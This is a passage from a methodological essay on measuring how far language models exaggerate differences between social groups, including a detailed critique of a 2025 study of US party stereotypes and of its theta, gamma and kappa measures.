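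Any measurement of a model's beliefs about groups needs at least four checks. The first is whether the result holds when the question is reworded. Jhang's direct answers differed by about nine points depending on whether the problem described success or failure. For dog ownership, a researcher can ask in separate conversations what share of a group own a dog and what share don't, and see whether the answers add up to 100%. Bias benchmarks built on single pairs of sentences can give contradictory results because a result from one wording may not hold for another.

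The researcher should also reverse the order of the groups and of the possible answers. Multiple questions should be asked in varying order or each in a new conversation, because Claude's estimate for the doctor changed by 21 points when it came after two other questions.

Repeated sampling shows how much of a gap is due to chance. Suppose a model plays members of groups A and B 100 times each and answers "yes" to owning a dog in 30% and 20% of runs. The standard error of the ten-point gap is about six points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per group, the standard error falls to about two points. Repetition can't correct a consistent error, such as Claude's answer of zero for nurses in all 420 sessions.

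The last check is to use two elicitation methods, such as stated percentages and role-play. If both show a gap in the same direction but of different sizes, the researcher can report the direction but not a single value of θ. If the gaps are in opposite directions, the result depends on the method as much as on the model.

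## True figures, comparison groups and the exaggeration score

A researcher who has reliable stated shares from a language model still needs true shares to compare them with. Every source of true figures has its own errors, and the researcher can't tell them apart from the model's errors using the score alone.

### Sources of true figures

Most true figures come from censuses, official labor statistics or opinion surveys. A census tries to count everyone, so its figures have little sampling error, but it covers only a few traits, such as age. Labor statistics, such as the share of nurses who are men, usually rest on large household surveys. Figures on opinions and feelings depend on what people report about themselves. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and the World Values Survey.

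How a survey selects its respondents matters as much as how many it has. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared models' answers for different ages with results from probability-based surveys in European countries. These surveys give every member of the population a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate the sampling error. With 1,000 respondents per group and shares near 50%, the standard error of the gap between two groups is about 2.2 percentage points. A measured gap of ten points is then clearly real, but if the measured gap is one point, the true gap could be zero or in the opposite direction.

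Figures also go out of date. Florida's 17.4% comes from the 2010 census, and the state's population has aged since, so a model that gave the current share would seem to overestimate. Naming the year in the question reduces this problem. For some traits the year hardly matters. Bordalo and colleagues note that Gallup's poll results on human origins had barely changed in three decades.

Official records can mislead. Arrest records, for example, count arrests rather than offenses. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups commit an offense, and police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first group, which they patrol heavily, but only 20% in the second. The arrest rates are 2% and 1%, a ratio of 2, even though both groups offend at the same rate. A model that gave equal shares of offenders would be right, but compared with arrest records it would seem to understate the difference between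 the groups. Arrest records are a sound standard only for questions about arrests.

The true figures may also describe a different group from the one in the question. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates for 90 societies with the average answers of students there. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was general and 0.30 when it was about students, so this mismatch explained little of the disagreement.

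The mismatch between the parties and self-described liberals and conservatives in the US election survey may matter more. Bordalo and colleagues argue that comparisons between issues remain informative if the mismatch is similar for most of them. That is reasonable, but the mismatch could still bias the estimate of how much people exaggerate overall. If the parties' programs were 1.5 times as far apart as their supporters' views on every issue, a person with accurate beliefs about the programs would get a γ of 0.25 instead of 0.

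Role-play can add another mismatch, because simulated respondents may differ from the surveyed ones in age or region. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even with the right mix of sex, age and region, estimates would be biased if simulated people in each combination answered differently from their real counterparts.

### Truth in the world and frequency in text

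A model's answer may match the text it learned from and still be wrong about the world. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) connect the kernel of truth with patterns in training data. Their example is a model that associates "woman" with "homemaker", an association they attribute both to history and to texts that reflect it.

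Suppose that 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that 40% of the Irish characters whose hair color writers mention are redheads. A model that answers 40% exaggerates the true figure but matches the text. Comparing its answer with the true figure shows whether a user would be misinformed, and comparing it with the text helps to locate the cause. An answer of 40% would suggest that the model copied the rate in its sources, while 60% would suggest that the prompt or later training had raised it.

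The second comparison is rarely possible, because developers of the leading models seldom publish their training text. Even with the text, a researcher would have to decide how to treat the many Irish characters whose hair color nobody mentions. For most models, researchers therefore have to use true figures about the world, which can show that a model exaggerates a gap but not where the exaggeration came from.

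### Choosing the comparison group

The researcher must choose a comparison group before the economic model can make a prediction, even if the figure for the target group is perfectly accurate. The table shows the model's predictions for the Irish if 10% of them have red hair and θ is 1.

| Redheads in the comparison group | True ratio | Predicted belief about the Irish |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55% |
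| 2% | 5 | 38% |
| 5% | 2 | 19% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.67 | 7% |

The first two rows matter most in practice because the exact share of redheads in the world is unknown. Jeoung and colleagues say only that it is less than 2%. Using 2% instead of 1% as the true figure changes the prediction by 17 points.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of θ. If a language model's estimate is that 38% of the Irish have red hair, θ is 1.0 when 2% of the comparison group have red hair and 0.71 when 1% do. If 10% do, no value of θ fits, because the economic model then predicts an accurate belief.

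When a question names only one group, it is unclear which population a language model compares it with. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* had models rate 150 everyday situations without naming a society, and each model's ratings resembled its own picture of the United States. This result concerns the default target group, not the comparison group, but it is a reason to doubt that models compare groups with the whole world. A researcher can name both groups in the question, or calculate θ for several plausible comparison groups and report the range.

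### The comparison-swap test

The dependence on the comparison group also allows a decisive test. The researcher keeps the target group the same, changes the comparison group, and checks whether the belief about the target group shifts as predicted. The T-shirt experiment used the same design with pictures instead of words.

Bordalo and colleagues' example of the Irish provides a good design. In separate conversations, the researcher asks what percentage of Irish people have red hair and what percentage are Catholic. The researcher words each question to mention the Irish alone, the Irish and Europeans in general, or the Irish and the Scots. The Scots have about the same share of redheads as the Irish but, in the example, a smaller share of Catholics than Europe as a whole. So replacing Europeans with Scots should lower the model's figure for red hair and raise its figure for Catholics. A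 general tendency to give higher or lower numbers when a prompt mentions a second group couldn't produce both changes.

The size of the shift gives an estimate of θ. In the formula for two types, the target group's true share is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when one belief is subtracted from the other:

θ = (believed log-odds beside group 1 − believed log-odds beside group 2) / (true log-odds of group 2 − true log-odds of group 1)

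Suppose a model states that 30% of the Irish have red hair when the question also mentions a population with 1% redheads, and 22% when it mentions one with 2%. The belief changes by 0.42 in log-odds and the comparison groups differ by 0.70, so θ is 0.42/0.70, or about 0.6. This estimate doesn't require knowing the true Irish share, and a constant tendency to overstate red hair cancels out. If θ is only 0.1, replacing a comparison group that has 10% redheads with one that has 1% would raise a belief of 10% to only 12%. The test works best with traits whose frequency differs widely between comparison groups.

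Several other effects could imitate or hide the predicted shift. One is that merely mentioning something in the prompt can change the answer. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that a pronoun earlier in the prompt predicted a model's choice of a later pronoun better than the stereotype about the person's role did, even though the two pronouns referred to different people. The predicted shift is zero when the comparison group has the same true share as the target group, so naming such a group shows how much mention alone changes the answer.

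The way a prompt identifies a group also has to stay the same. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as names and explicit descriptions. Changes in models' responses had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White identities when the type of cue was the same, but only about 0.66 for the same group when the type of cue differed. If a researcher changed the comparison group and the type of cue together, the cue could easily have the larger effect.

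The belief could also move toward the comparison group. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, found that people's economic decisions tend to move away from a comparison point that concerns an input, such as a typical hourly wage, and toward one that concerns an outcome, such as typical daily earnings. If language models behave similarly, asking first for the Scottish percentage might pull the Irish estimate toward it, because both are the same kind of outcome. It is therefore safest to name the comparison group without asking for its figure.

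No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. Jeoung and colleagues always compared Republicans with Democrats. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varied the place, year, style and observer in a set of stereotype questions, but not the comparison group.

The closest test, in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), concerned shopping. It examined a related theory by some of the economists behind the stereotype model, including Shleifer. According to this theory, context changes how people weigh price against quality, so a shopper in an organic farm store cares more about the quality of a jar of jam and less about its price. Twelve language models chose between standard and premium products after a cue that presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter.

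The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after the first kind of cue, as the theory predicts. The researchers then varied prices and quality slightly to measure how much weight ten of the models gave to each. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes in weight, and 12% showed both changes in reverse. A model's answers can therefore move in the predicted direction even when the predicted mechanism isn't the cause, so a swap test should use several comparison groups and check whether one value of θ fits all the shifts.

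The shopping results also show why the test should include a question that names only the target group. Without a cue, the models already leaned toward premium products, so most of the difference came from the practical cues, which a comparison of the two contrasting conditions alone would not have revealed.

### From stated shares to θ

Until someone runs the swap test, researchers have to estimate θ by comparing stated shares with true ones. For a trait with two types, rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate from the target group alone:

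θ = (stated log-odds − true log-odds) / (true log-odds − true log-odds of the comparison group)

Suppose the true shares are 60% in group A and 50% in group B, and a model states 75% and 40%.

| | True share | True log-odds | Stated share | Stated log-odds | θ from this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 0.405 | 75% | 1.099 | 1.71 |
| Group B | 50% | 0 | 40% | −0.405 | 1.00 |
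| Gap | 10 points | 0.405 | 35 points | 1.504 | |

The gap between the two groups gives a third estimate of θ. In log-odds, the measured gap is 3.71 times the true gap. The economic model multiplies the true gap by 1 + 2θ, so θ is 1.35. This estimate is always the average of the two single-group estimates.

If the economic model explained everything, all the estimates would agree. They differ here because the language model also overstates the trait in general. With a θ of 1.35 and no general overstatement, it would have stated about 72% and 37%. Adding 0.14 to both log-odds gives 75% and 40%. A general overstatement raises the estimate from the group with the larger share and lowers the estimate from the other group, but it cancels out in the gap. The gap therefore gives the best single estimate, and the difference between the two groups' estimates shows how much the language model overstates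 or understates the trait in general.

The gap's advantage depends on the assumption that beliefs about both groups are distorted. *Fairness in representation* (2019) used a similar weighting rule but assumed that beliefs about the majority group are accurate. The stated gap is then 1 + θ times the true one. If a stated gap is twice the true one, θ is 0.5 if beliefs about both groups are distorted, as Bordalo and colleagues assume, and 1 if beliefs about the majority group are accurate. Values of θ from different studies are comparable only if the studies make the same assumption.

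### Small true gaps

θ has the true gap in its denominator, so it is very unstable when the groups are similar. In the next table, a model gives the correct 50% for group B but is four points off for group A.

| True shares, A and B | Stated shares, A and B | True gap in log-odds | θ from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 50% | 55%, 50% | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 51%, 50% | 47%, 50% | 0.04 | −2.0 |
| 60%, 50% | 64%, 50% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
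| 60%, 50% | 56%, 50% | 0.41 | −0.20 |

The same error produces a much larger θ for the similar groups than for the others. Using group A alone would double the two positive values, to 4.0 and 0.42. A change of wording can easily cause a difference of four points, so a θ of 2 for shares of 51% and 50% is hardly evidence of exaggeration.

Errors in the true figures also make θ uncertain. In the example with stated shares of 75% and 40%, suppose the true shares of 60% and 50% come from a survey of 1,000 people per group. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 0.23 to 0.58 in log-odds, so θ could range from about 0.8 to 2.8, even if the model gave the same answer every time.

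A stated share of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. Vitali and Banaji also ran their task with pilots and flight attendants in place of doctors and nurses. At least 91% of each model's ratios were infinite for targets of either sex, compared with about 24% of people's. They had planned to test whether the ratios differed between male and female targets, but neither model gave finite ratios for both.

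### Averages and spread

For answers on a scale, γ plays the part of θ. Rearranging the formula for means gives:

γ = (stated mean − true mean) / (true mean − true mean of the comparison group)

If the true means of two groups are 4.6 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale and a model places the first group at 5.5, γ is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If the true means are 4.1 and 4.0 and the model places the first group at 5.0, the error is still 0.9 but γ is 9. Averaging γ across questions therefore lets a few questions with small gaps between the true means dominate the result. Jeoung and colleagues averaged γ this way, and in eight of their twelve results for language models the standard deviation was larger than the average.

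*When Synthetic Users Fail* avoided this division by measuring the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people but 60 to 69% among simulated ones. This measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish an exaggerated difference from a reversed one. It also rises if a model's answers vary too little within each group.

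Suppose two equally large groups have means of 4.5 and 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If a model gets both means right but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group, group membership explains 50%. A high percentage may therefore reflect a lack of variety within groups, which is common in role-played answers, rather than a belief that the groups are further apart. Reporting both γ and the spread within each group distinguishes these explanations.

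### Pooling across traits

Estimating θ from all the traits together gives a more stable result than averaging a separate θ for each trait. The researcher plots each trait's stated gap against its true gap, both in log-odds, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope estimates 1 + 2θ. Traits with large true gaps affect the slope more, as they should, because they carry more information.

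In one case, a model stated 55% for group A when the true figure was 51%. In another, it stated 64% when the true figure was 60%. It correctly stated 50% for group B in both cases. Calculating θ separately for each case gives 2.0 and 0.21, which average 1.1, whereas fitting one line to both cases gives 0.23.

Passing the line through zero also keeps the slope from depending on which way a trait is counted. Counting non-owners instead of dog owners reverses the sign of both gaps but leaves the slope unchanged. If the direction of the scale has a fixed meaning, such as favorable or unfavorable, the line can also include a constant, which shows whether the model favors one group even where no true difference exists. In the two cases above, including a constant lowers θ to 0.01, because the model added four points to group A each time. Two traits are far too few to establish this, but with dozens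 a researcher could test for a constant shift separately from exaggeration.

Errors in the true gaps make the slope too flat, so a poor survey can hide exaggeration. One remedy is to include only traits whose true gap is several times its standard error, and to choose them before looking at the model's answers. Traits with no true gap are still useful because they can reveal differences the model invents, but their results are best reported separately, in percentage points.

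An uncertainty interval should reflect the choice of traits as well as the randomness of answers. A *bootstrap* repeatedly draws traits at random from the list, allowing repeats, and estimates θ each time. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Related questions should stay together in each draw. Bordalo and colleagues, whose election data covered the same issues in several years, grouped the observations by issue when calculating standard errors. The researcher should also repeat the estimate with different wordings, because asking one wording thousands of times narrows the interval without showing whether the result holds for other wordings.

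### Comparing rival models

A model can overstate the gap between groups for reasons other than contrast between them. Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3.1 questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration, and proposed that models favor the most common answer in a group because it is most likely to be correct. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) also found that answers were concentrated on the most common category when simulated respondents had only demographic details. This *sharpening* makes large shares larger and small shares smaller, the opposite of a pull toward the middle.

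The table shows what each tendency would do to the dog owners, with true shares of 30% and 20%.

| Tendency | Group A | Group B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Contrast, θ = 0.5 | 36% | 16% | 1.08 |
| Sharpening, log-odds doubled | 16% | 6% | 1.08 |
| Pull toward 50%, log-odds halved | 40% | 33% | 0.27 |

Contrast and sharpening double the gap, so a score based on the gap alone would give both a θ of 0.5. But contrast raises group A's share, while sharpening lowers it. A regression across many traits can use this difference:

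stated log-odds of a group = constant + a × its true log-odds + b × true log-odds of the other group

Contrast makes *b* negative, while sharpening and a pull toward the middle leave it at zero. If contrast occurs with either of the others, *a* + *b* measures that other tendency. The sum is above 1 for sharpening and below 1 for a pull, and dividing −*b* by it gives θ.

The same calculation works for averages, with γ in place of θ. For people's beliefs about conservatives, the coefficients from the morality survey give a γ of 0.35 / (1.02 − 0.35) = 0.52. The coefficients from the election survey add up to only 0.12, so γ is about 7, which is too unstable to interpret.

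The regression works poorly when traits that are common in one group are also common in the other, because it can't separate the effects of the two true shares. Including traits that are common in only one group helps. A further check is to fit each rival model to half of the traits and compare how well it predicts the stated shares for the other half. A model with more adjustable numbers always fits the first half at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but it may predict the second half worse.

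Even a clearly negative *b* would not establish the cause, because a language model could have learned exaggerated contrasts from its training text. Its answer about the target group would then reflect those contrasts whichever comparison group the question named. Only the comparison-swap test can show whether the comparison in the question changes the belief.

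## The 2025 study of political party stereotypes

Bordalo and colleagues found that Americans exaggerate the differences between liberals and conservatives. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Jeoung and colleagues asked language models to place the two main US parties on similar survey scales. They compared the models' answers with the views of the parties' supporters and, where they could, with people's guesses about those views. The study appears to be the most direct application of the economic model to language models.

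### Questions and models

Ten questions, on topics such as abortion, health insurance and defense spending, came from the American National Election Studies, which Bordalo and colleagues had also used. The abortion question used a scale from 1 to 4, and the other nine used a scale from 1 to 7. Each true average comes from at least 2,800 people who identified with the party or leaned toward it.

The other 30 questions came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures what matters to people when they judge right and wrong. It covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The true averages come from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats, who described only their own views, so there are no human guesses for comparison. The researchers reversed some scales so that higher numbers always meant the more Republican answer.

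The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama2-70b, Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-72b, all since replaced by newer models. Each model answered each question 20 times per party, and the answers to the election questions hardly varied. GPT-4 gave the same number all 20 times for 13 of the 20 combinations of question and party, and Llama2-70b did so for 19. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 2 changed its average error by only about 0.1 points.

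### The exaggeration of party positions

The researchers measured exaggeration with γ, the error in a stated average divided by the true gap between the parties. They calculated it only from the answers about Republicans. On health insurance, for example, Republicans' true average was 4.9 and Democrats' was 3.1. GPT-4 placed Republicans at 6.0, which is 1.1 points too high. Dividing that error by the true gap of 1.8 gives a γ of 0.61.

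The next table shows the average γ, with the standard deviation across questions in parentheses. The third column gives the factor by which the gap between the parties grows, 1 + 2γ, assuming the same γ for both parties. The fourth column divides the sum of the stated gaps on the election questions by the sum of the true gaps, which doesn't require that assumption. Both sums use the averages that Jeoung and colleagues report for each question.

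| | γ, election questions | Gap factor implied by γ | Gap factor from the stated gaps | γ, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 (1.16) | 1.9 | 1.4 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.60 (1.13) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.45 (0.67) |
| Llama2-70b | 0.86 (1.74) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Llama3-8b | 0.59 (2.19) | 2.2 | not available | −0.33 (2.18) |
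| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.76 (1.75) | 2.5 | not available | 0.90 (0.51) |

Gemini declined to answer the question on aid to Black Americans, so its fourth-column figure covers nine questions.

The two gap factors differ for two reasons. One is that γ is unstable when the true gap is small. On women's rights, the parties' supporters were only 0.27 points apart, and people's γ was 3.26. Without that question, people's average γ falls from 0.44 to 0.13.

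A γ calculated from Republicans alone can also miss exaggeration altogether. One question asked whether protecting the rights of people accused of crimes matters more than stopping crime. Republicans' true average was 4.56 and Democrats' was 4.07. People placed the parties at 4.09 and 3.37, exaggerating the gap from 0.49 to 0.72 points. But they also placed both parties too low, so the γ for Republicans was −0.95.

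The ranking of GPT-3.5 and Gemini far above GPT-4 is therefore unreliable. GPT-4 moved Democrats by 1.3 points on average and Republicans by 0.8, so a measure that ignores Democrats understates GPT-4's exaggeration. The three models are close together when compared by the stated gaps.

The main finding, that these models exaggerated more than people did, doesn't depend on γ. GPT-4 gave a wider gap between the parties than people did on all ten election questions, Gemini on all nine it answered, GPT-3.5 on nine of ten and Llama2-70b on only seven. Jeoung and colleagues write that every model's gaps were larger than the real ones, but Llama2-70b's were smaller on two questions. It placed both parties at 4 on the rights of the accused, where they actually differed, and its gap on government services was 1 point when the true gap was 1.55.

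Llama3-8b was the exception on the moral questions, placing Republicans as much as 1.6 points below their true averages on authority, loyalty and purity. It also placed Democrats too low on these subjects, so its negative γ partly reflects a general tendency to give low numbers and isn't simply evidence that it underestimated the differences between the parties.

### Whether distinctive positions explain the exaggeration

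To test whether distinctive positions cause the exaggeration, the researchers adapted the equations that Bordalo and colleagues used for people, with ε (epsilon) in place of λ. R is again the share of Republicans at certain positions divided by the share of Democrats there, but it now covers the two positions with the highest true ratios for Republicans instead of the three most conservative ones. For each party, ε is the amount by which the model placed Republicans too high, or Democrats too low, divided by R − 1.

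Bordalo and colleagues estimated λ by regression across many questions, a method that could have shown that errors were unrelated to the ratio. Jeoung and colleagues instead solved the equations separately for each question and averaged the results. Because R is above 1 whenever the two parties' answers differ, a positive ε for Republicans means only that the model placed them too high, whether or not distinctiveness had anything to do with the error.

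The size of ε is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 placed Democrats 1.56 points too low on women's rights and 1.46 points too low on the scale from liberal to conservative. These errors are nearly equal, but ε is 3.93 for women's rights and 0.31 for the liberal–conservative scale, because the parties' supporters differed little on the first and a great deal on the second.

On the election questions, the average ε for Democrats was positive for all six models, from 0.92 to 4.00. For Republicans it was positive for four models but negative for GPT-4 (−0.08) and Llama2-70b (−0.84). On the moral questions, only Llama3-8b's value for Republicans was negative, at −0.46.

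The two negative averages on the election questions conflict with the study's own detailed results. GPT-4 placed Republicans above their true average on all ten questions, though only barely on two, so its ε for Republicans can't be negative on any question or on average. The researchers' ten values for GPT-4 average 0.68, and those for Llama2-70b average 0.60. The negative averages are therefore probably errors in the summary table.

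Some other entries also look wrong. For Llama3-8b on the election questions, the study reports a γ of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 2.19, and the same two figures for ε on Republicans. For Qwen2.5-72b, the figures are 0.76 and 1.75 for γ and 0.75 and 1.75 for ε. The two measures divide the same error by different numbers, so converting γ to ε means multiplying by about a third on the liberal–conservative scale and by about 1.2 on aid to Black Americans. The averages and standard deviations are very unlikely to both match after that conversion, and they don't for the other four models, so a copying error is more likely. The conference version contains the same figures as the March 2025 preprint, and neither gives question-by-question results for these two models, so it is impossible to tell which entries are correct.

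The researchers also tested the economic model's prediction that errors are larger when a group's most distinctive position is not its most common one. Among Republicans, position 6 was the most distinctive on both the liberal–conservative and defense spending scales. It was also the most common on the liberal–conservative scale, but position 4 was the most common on defense spending. All four language models in this comparison overestimated Republicans' average on defense spending, by 0.31 to 2.01 points. Each model's error was larger there than on the liberal–conservative scale, where errors ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 points.

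This result fits the prediction, but it is based on only two of the ten questions. It is also hard to reconcile with the equations for ε, in which errors grow with the ratio. Position 6 was 5.86 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats on the liberal–conservative scale and 2.36 times as common on defense spending, so if ε were constant, errors should be larger on the liberal–conservative scale, not on defense spending.

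### The third measure and its flaws

For their experiments with corrective prompts, Jeoung and colleagues used a third quantity, κ (kappa). They found the position with the highest believed ratio in the model's answers and divided that ratio by the position's true share among Republicans:

κ = believed ratio of the position / true share of Republicans who hold it

They interpret a high κ as a high risk of stereotyping. To avoid dividing by zero, they added one to the count of every possible answer.

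For example, GPT-4 placed Republicans at 6 and Democrats at 2 on the liberal–conservative scale all 20 times. Adding 1 to each count gives a believed ratio of (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21 for position 6. Since 37% of Republicans placed themselves there, κ is 21 / 0.37, or about 57.

This calculation treats the 20 answers as a distribution of Republicans' views. But the question asked for a single position, so 20 identical answers show only that the model answered consistently. If asked for percentages, it might not put every Republican at 6.

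Dividing by a true share creates another problem. If a model's belief is accurate, its believed ratio is the share of Republicans divided by the share of Democrats. Dividing again by the share of Republicans leaves:

κ for an accurate belief = 1 / true share of Democrats who hold the position

For accurate answers, κ thus measures only how rare a position is among Democrats. κ is 2 if half of Democrats hold the position and 50 if 2% do. Rare positions also inflate κ when answers are inaccurate. For example, a believed ratio of 5 gives a κ of 10 for a position that half of Republicans hold and 250 for one that 2% hold.

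The survey data have an average κ of 17.76 on the election questions. Llama3-8b scored 10.84 and Qwen2.5-72b 10.98, so by this measure their answers were less stereotyped than the survey data. Yet both models had a positive γ on the same questions, which indicates exaggeration. A κ below the survey's value is therefore not a sign of accuracy, and a falling κ can be one only if it moves toward that value.

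### Corrective prompts

Psychologists have found that people can sometimes correct a judgment once they know that a mental shortcut influenced it. Jeoung and colleagues tried three similar corrections on the models:

- **Awareness:** an explanation of the representativeness heuristic before the question.
- **Reasons:** an added request to give reasons for the answer.
- **Feedback:** the model's first answer and the same explanation, with a request to revise the answer.

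The table shows the average κ on the election questions.

| | No correction | Awareness | Reasons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.72 | 26.65 | 32.70 | 25.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.99 | 21.66 | 19.21 | 40.90 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.06 | 26.89 | 23.41 | 14.15 |
| Llama2-70b | 83.34 | 22.17 | 22.25 | 42.62 |
| Llama3-8b | 10.84 | 16.89 | 8.53 | 12.37 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 10.98 | 10.19 | 9.90 | 10.34 |

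Averaged over the models, asking for reasons lowered κ most on the election questions, and feedback lowered it most on the moral ones. In Jeoung and colleagues' figures, the uncorrected prompts had the highest κ in nine of the twelve combinations of model and questionnaire, although they write that this was consistently the case. Llama3-8b's κ rose with awareness and feedback on the election questions and with reasons and feedback on the moral ones. Qwen2.5-72b's rose slightly with awareness and reasons on the moral ones.

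A change in the number of answers could account for much of the large drops in κ for the other four models. When a model always gives the same answer, its believed ratio is the number of answers plus one, which is 21 with 20 answers and 6 with five. Cutting the number from 20 to 5 would therefore divide κ by 3.5 for such a model, even if its answers stayed the same.

GPT-4's κ fell by exactly this factor on four election questions, with both the awareness prompt and the request for reasons. On the liberal–conservative scale, for example, it fell from 56.65 to 16.18, which is 6 divided by the true share of 37%. κ was also 16.18 for Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70b with at least one corrective prompt each. The study reports 20 repetitions, so the smaller number is inferred from the arithmetic, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

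A single question could also dominate an average. Feedback raised GPT-3.5's κ on the liberal–conservative scale from 55 to 294, while its κ with feedback on the other nine questions averaged about 13. Since the believed ratio can't exceed 21 with 20 answers, the position that produced the κ of 294 must have been one that at most 7% of Republicans hold.

The researchers did not report γ or the corrected averages for these prompts, so their results can't show whether any of the three corrections brought the models' answers closer to the truth.

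### How much of the stated gap might be real

As in the human data, part of the exaggeration may come from comparing beliefs about parties with the views of their supporters. The study's wording makes this harder to judge. Its example question names "the Democratic Party", but its list of prompts inserts "Democrats" or "Republicans", which could mean either the party or its supporters.

If people were entirely right about the parties, the whole difference between their answers and the supporters' views would reflect a real difference between parties and supporters. Even then, GPT-4's gaps would be too large by a factor of 2.1, and those of GPT-3.5 and Gemini by a factor of about 2.3. For Llama2-70b, the factor would fall to 1.4. The mismatch between parties and supporters is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between people and the three commercial models.

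A more serious concern is that the researchers used a data file that covers 1948 to 2020 but named no year in their prompts. Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on many issues over that period, so a model that described the parties as they were in the early 2020s would seem to exaggerate when compared with an average over earlier years. The human guesses don't have this problem, because respondents placed themselves and the parties in the same surveys. Comparing the models with recent surveys only, or naming a year in the prompt, would show how much of the difference between models and people remains.

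### Later training and practical effects

Jeoung and colleagues also looked at whether later training with human ratings might cause the exaggeration. They compared Llama2-70b with the version from before this training, and the two gave the same answer in 40% of the combinations of election question and party. The earlier version often gave lower numbers for Republicans, so the researchers suggest that the training may increase exaggeration.

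The gaps give some support to this suggestion. Summed over the ten questions, the earlier version's gap was 1.5 times the true one, compared with 2.0 times after training. But the earlier version's answers were erratic. It reversed the parties on urban unrest, placed both at 1 on aid to Black Americans, and put them at opposite ends of the scale on health insurance. Several of its standard deviations are also exactly what two or three answers would produce, so the smaller total gap may be due more to noise than to better knowledge of the parties.

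In another experiment, four models judged whether 3,547 statements by US politicians were true. If party stereotypes influenced these judgments, naming the speaker's party might make them less accurate. Naming the party lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.5% to 59.7%, raised GPT-4's from 67.7% to 69.6% and left Gemini's at 62.2%. Llama2-70b answered only about 4% of the questions that named the party. The experiment found no consistent effect. The researchers did not test whether the models with the most exaggerated beliefs lost the most accuracy.

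### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these measurements on current models. The closest evidence comes from simulated survey respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and had them answer in each person's place. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real ones. This gap was most extreme for GPT-6.1-Sol, the largest of the three models.

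These figures aren't comparable with the gap factors above, because explained variation grows with the square of the gap. Party gaps about 1.6 to 2.8 times the real size would produce these figures if the models' answers varied as much in total as people's. The gaps would be smaller if the answers varied too little, as role-played answers often do. GPT-6.1-Sol also answered all the questions for a simulated person at once, which may have made its answers follow one party line more closely. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that only the models of 2023 and 2024 exaggerated party differences.

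Models may also differ in what they exaggerate. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Gemini play Republicans and Democrats who received briefing material and then answered questions about the parties. On the opposing party, Gemini's answers were close to people's, while GPT-5.1's went in the opposite direction. On their own party, GPT-5.1's answers went in the same direction as people's but too far, while Gemini's went in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 followed a stereotype that partisans are hostile to their opponents, and Gemini followed a stereotype that they favor their own side. This difference concerns how partisans feel about the parties, so a γ for where the parties stand on policy would not reveal it.

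## Exaggeration, compression and invention in other data

Language models often exaggerate the differences between groups, but not always. The models that Jeoung and colleagues tested mostly overstated the differences between the two US parties. On other subjects, researchers have found models that shrink real differences to less than half their size or describe differences that aren't in the data. None of these researchers used the economic model, and their measures convert to θ or γ only roughly or not at all.

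### Wider gaps and less variety

A language model can make two groups look too distinct by placing their averages too far apart or by making the members of each group too alike. Many studies report the share of variation that group membership explains, but this measure does not separate the two errors. The table extends the earlier example of two equal-sized groups on a seven-point scale.

| | Group means | Standard deviation within each group | γ | Variation explained by group |
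|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 | – | 10% |
| Gap too wide | 5.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Too little variety | 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Gap too narrow, very little variety | 4.25 and 3.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 50% |

In the last row, the model understates the difference between the groups, yet group membership explains five times as much of the variation as it should.

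The rise from 1.5% to as much as 67% for political views and confidence in banks, in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, has the same ambiguity. It means the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them was about 11.5 times too large. Gaps between groups that were 11.5 times too wide could alone explain this, as could group members who differed less than a tenth as much as real people do, but both errors probably contributed.

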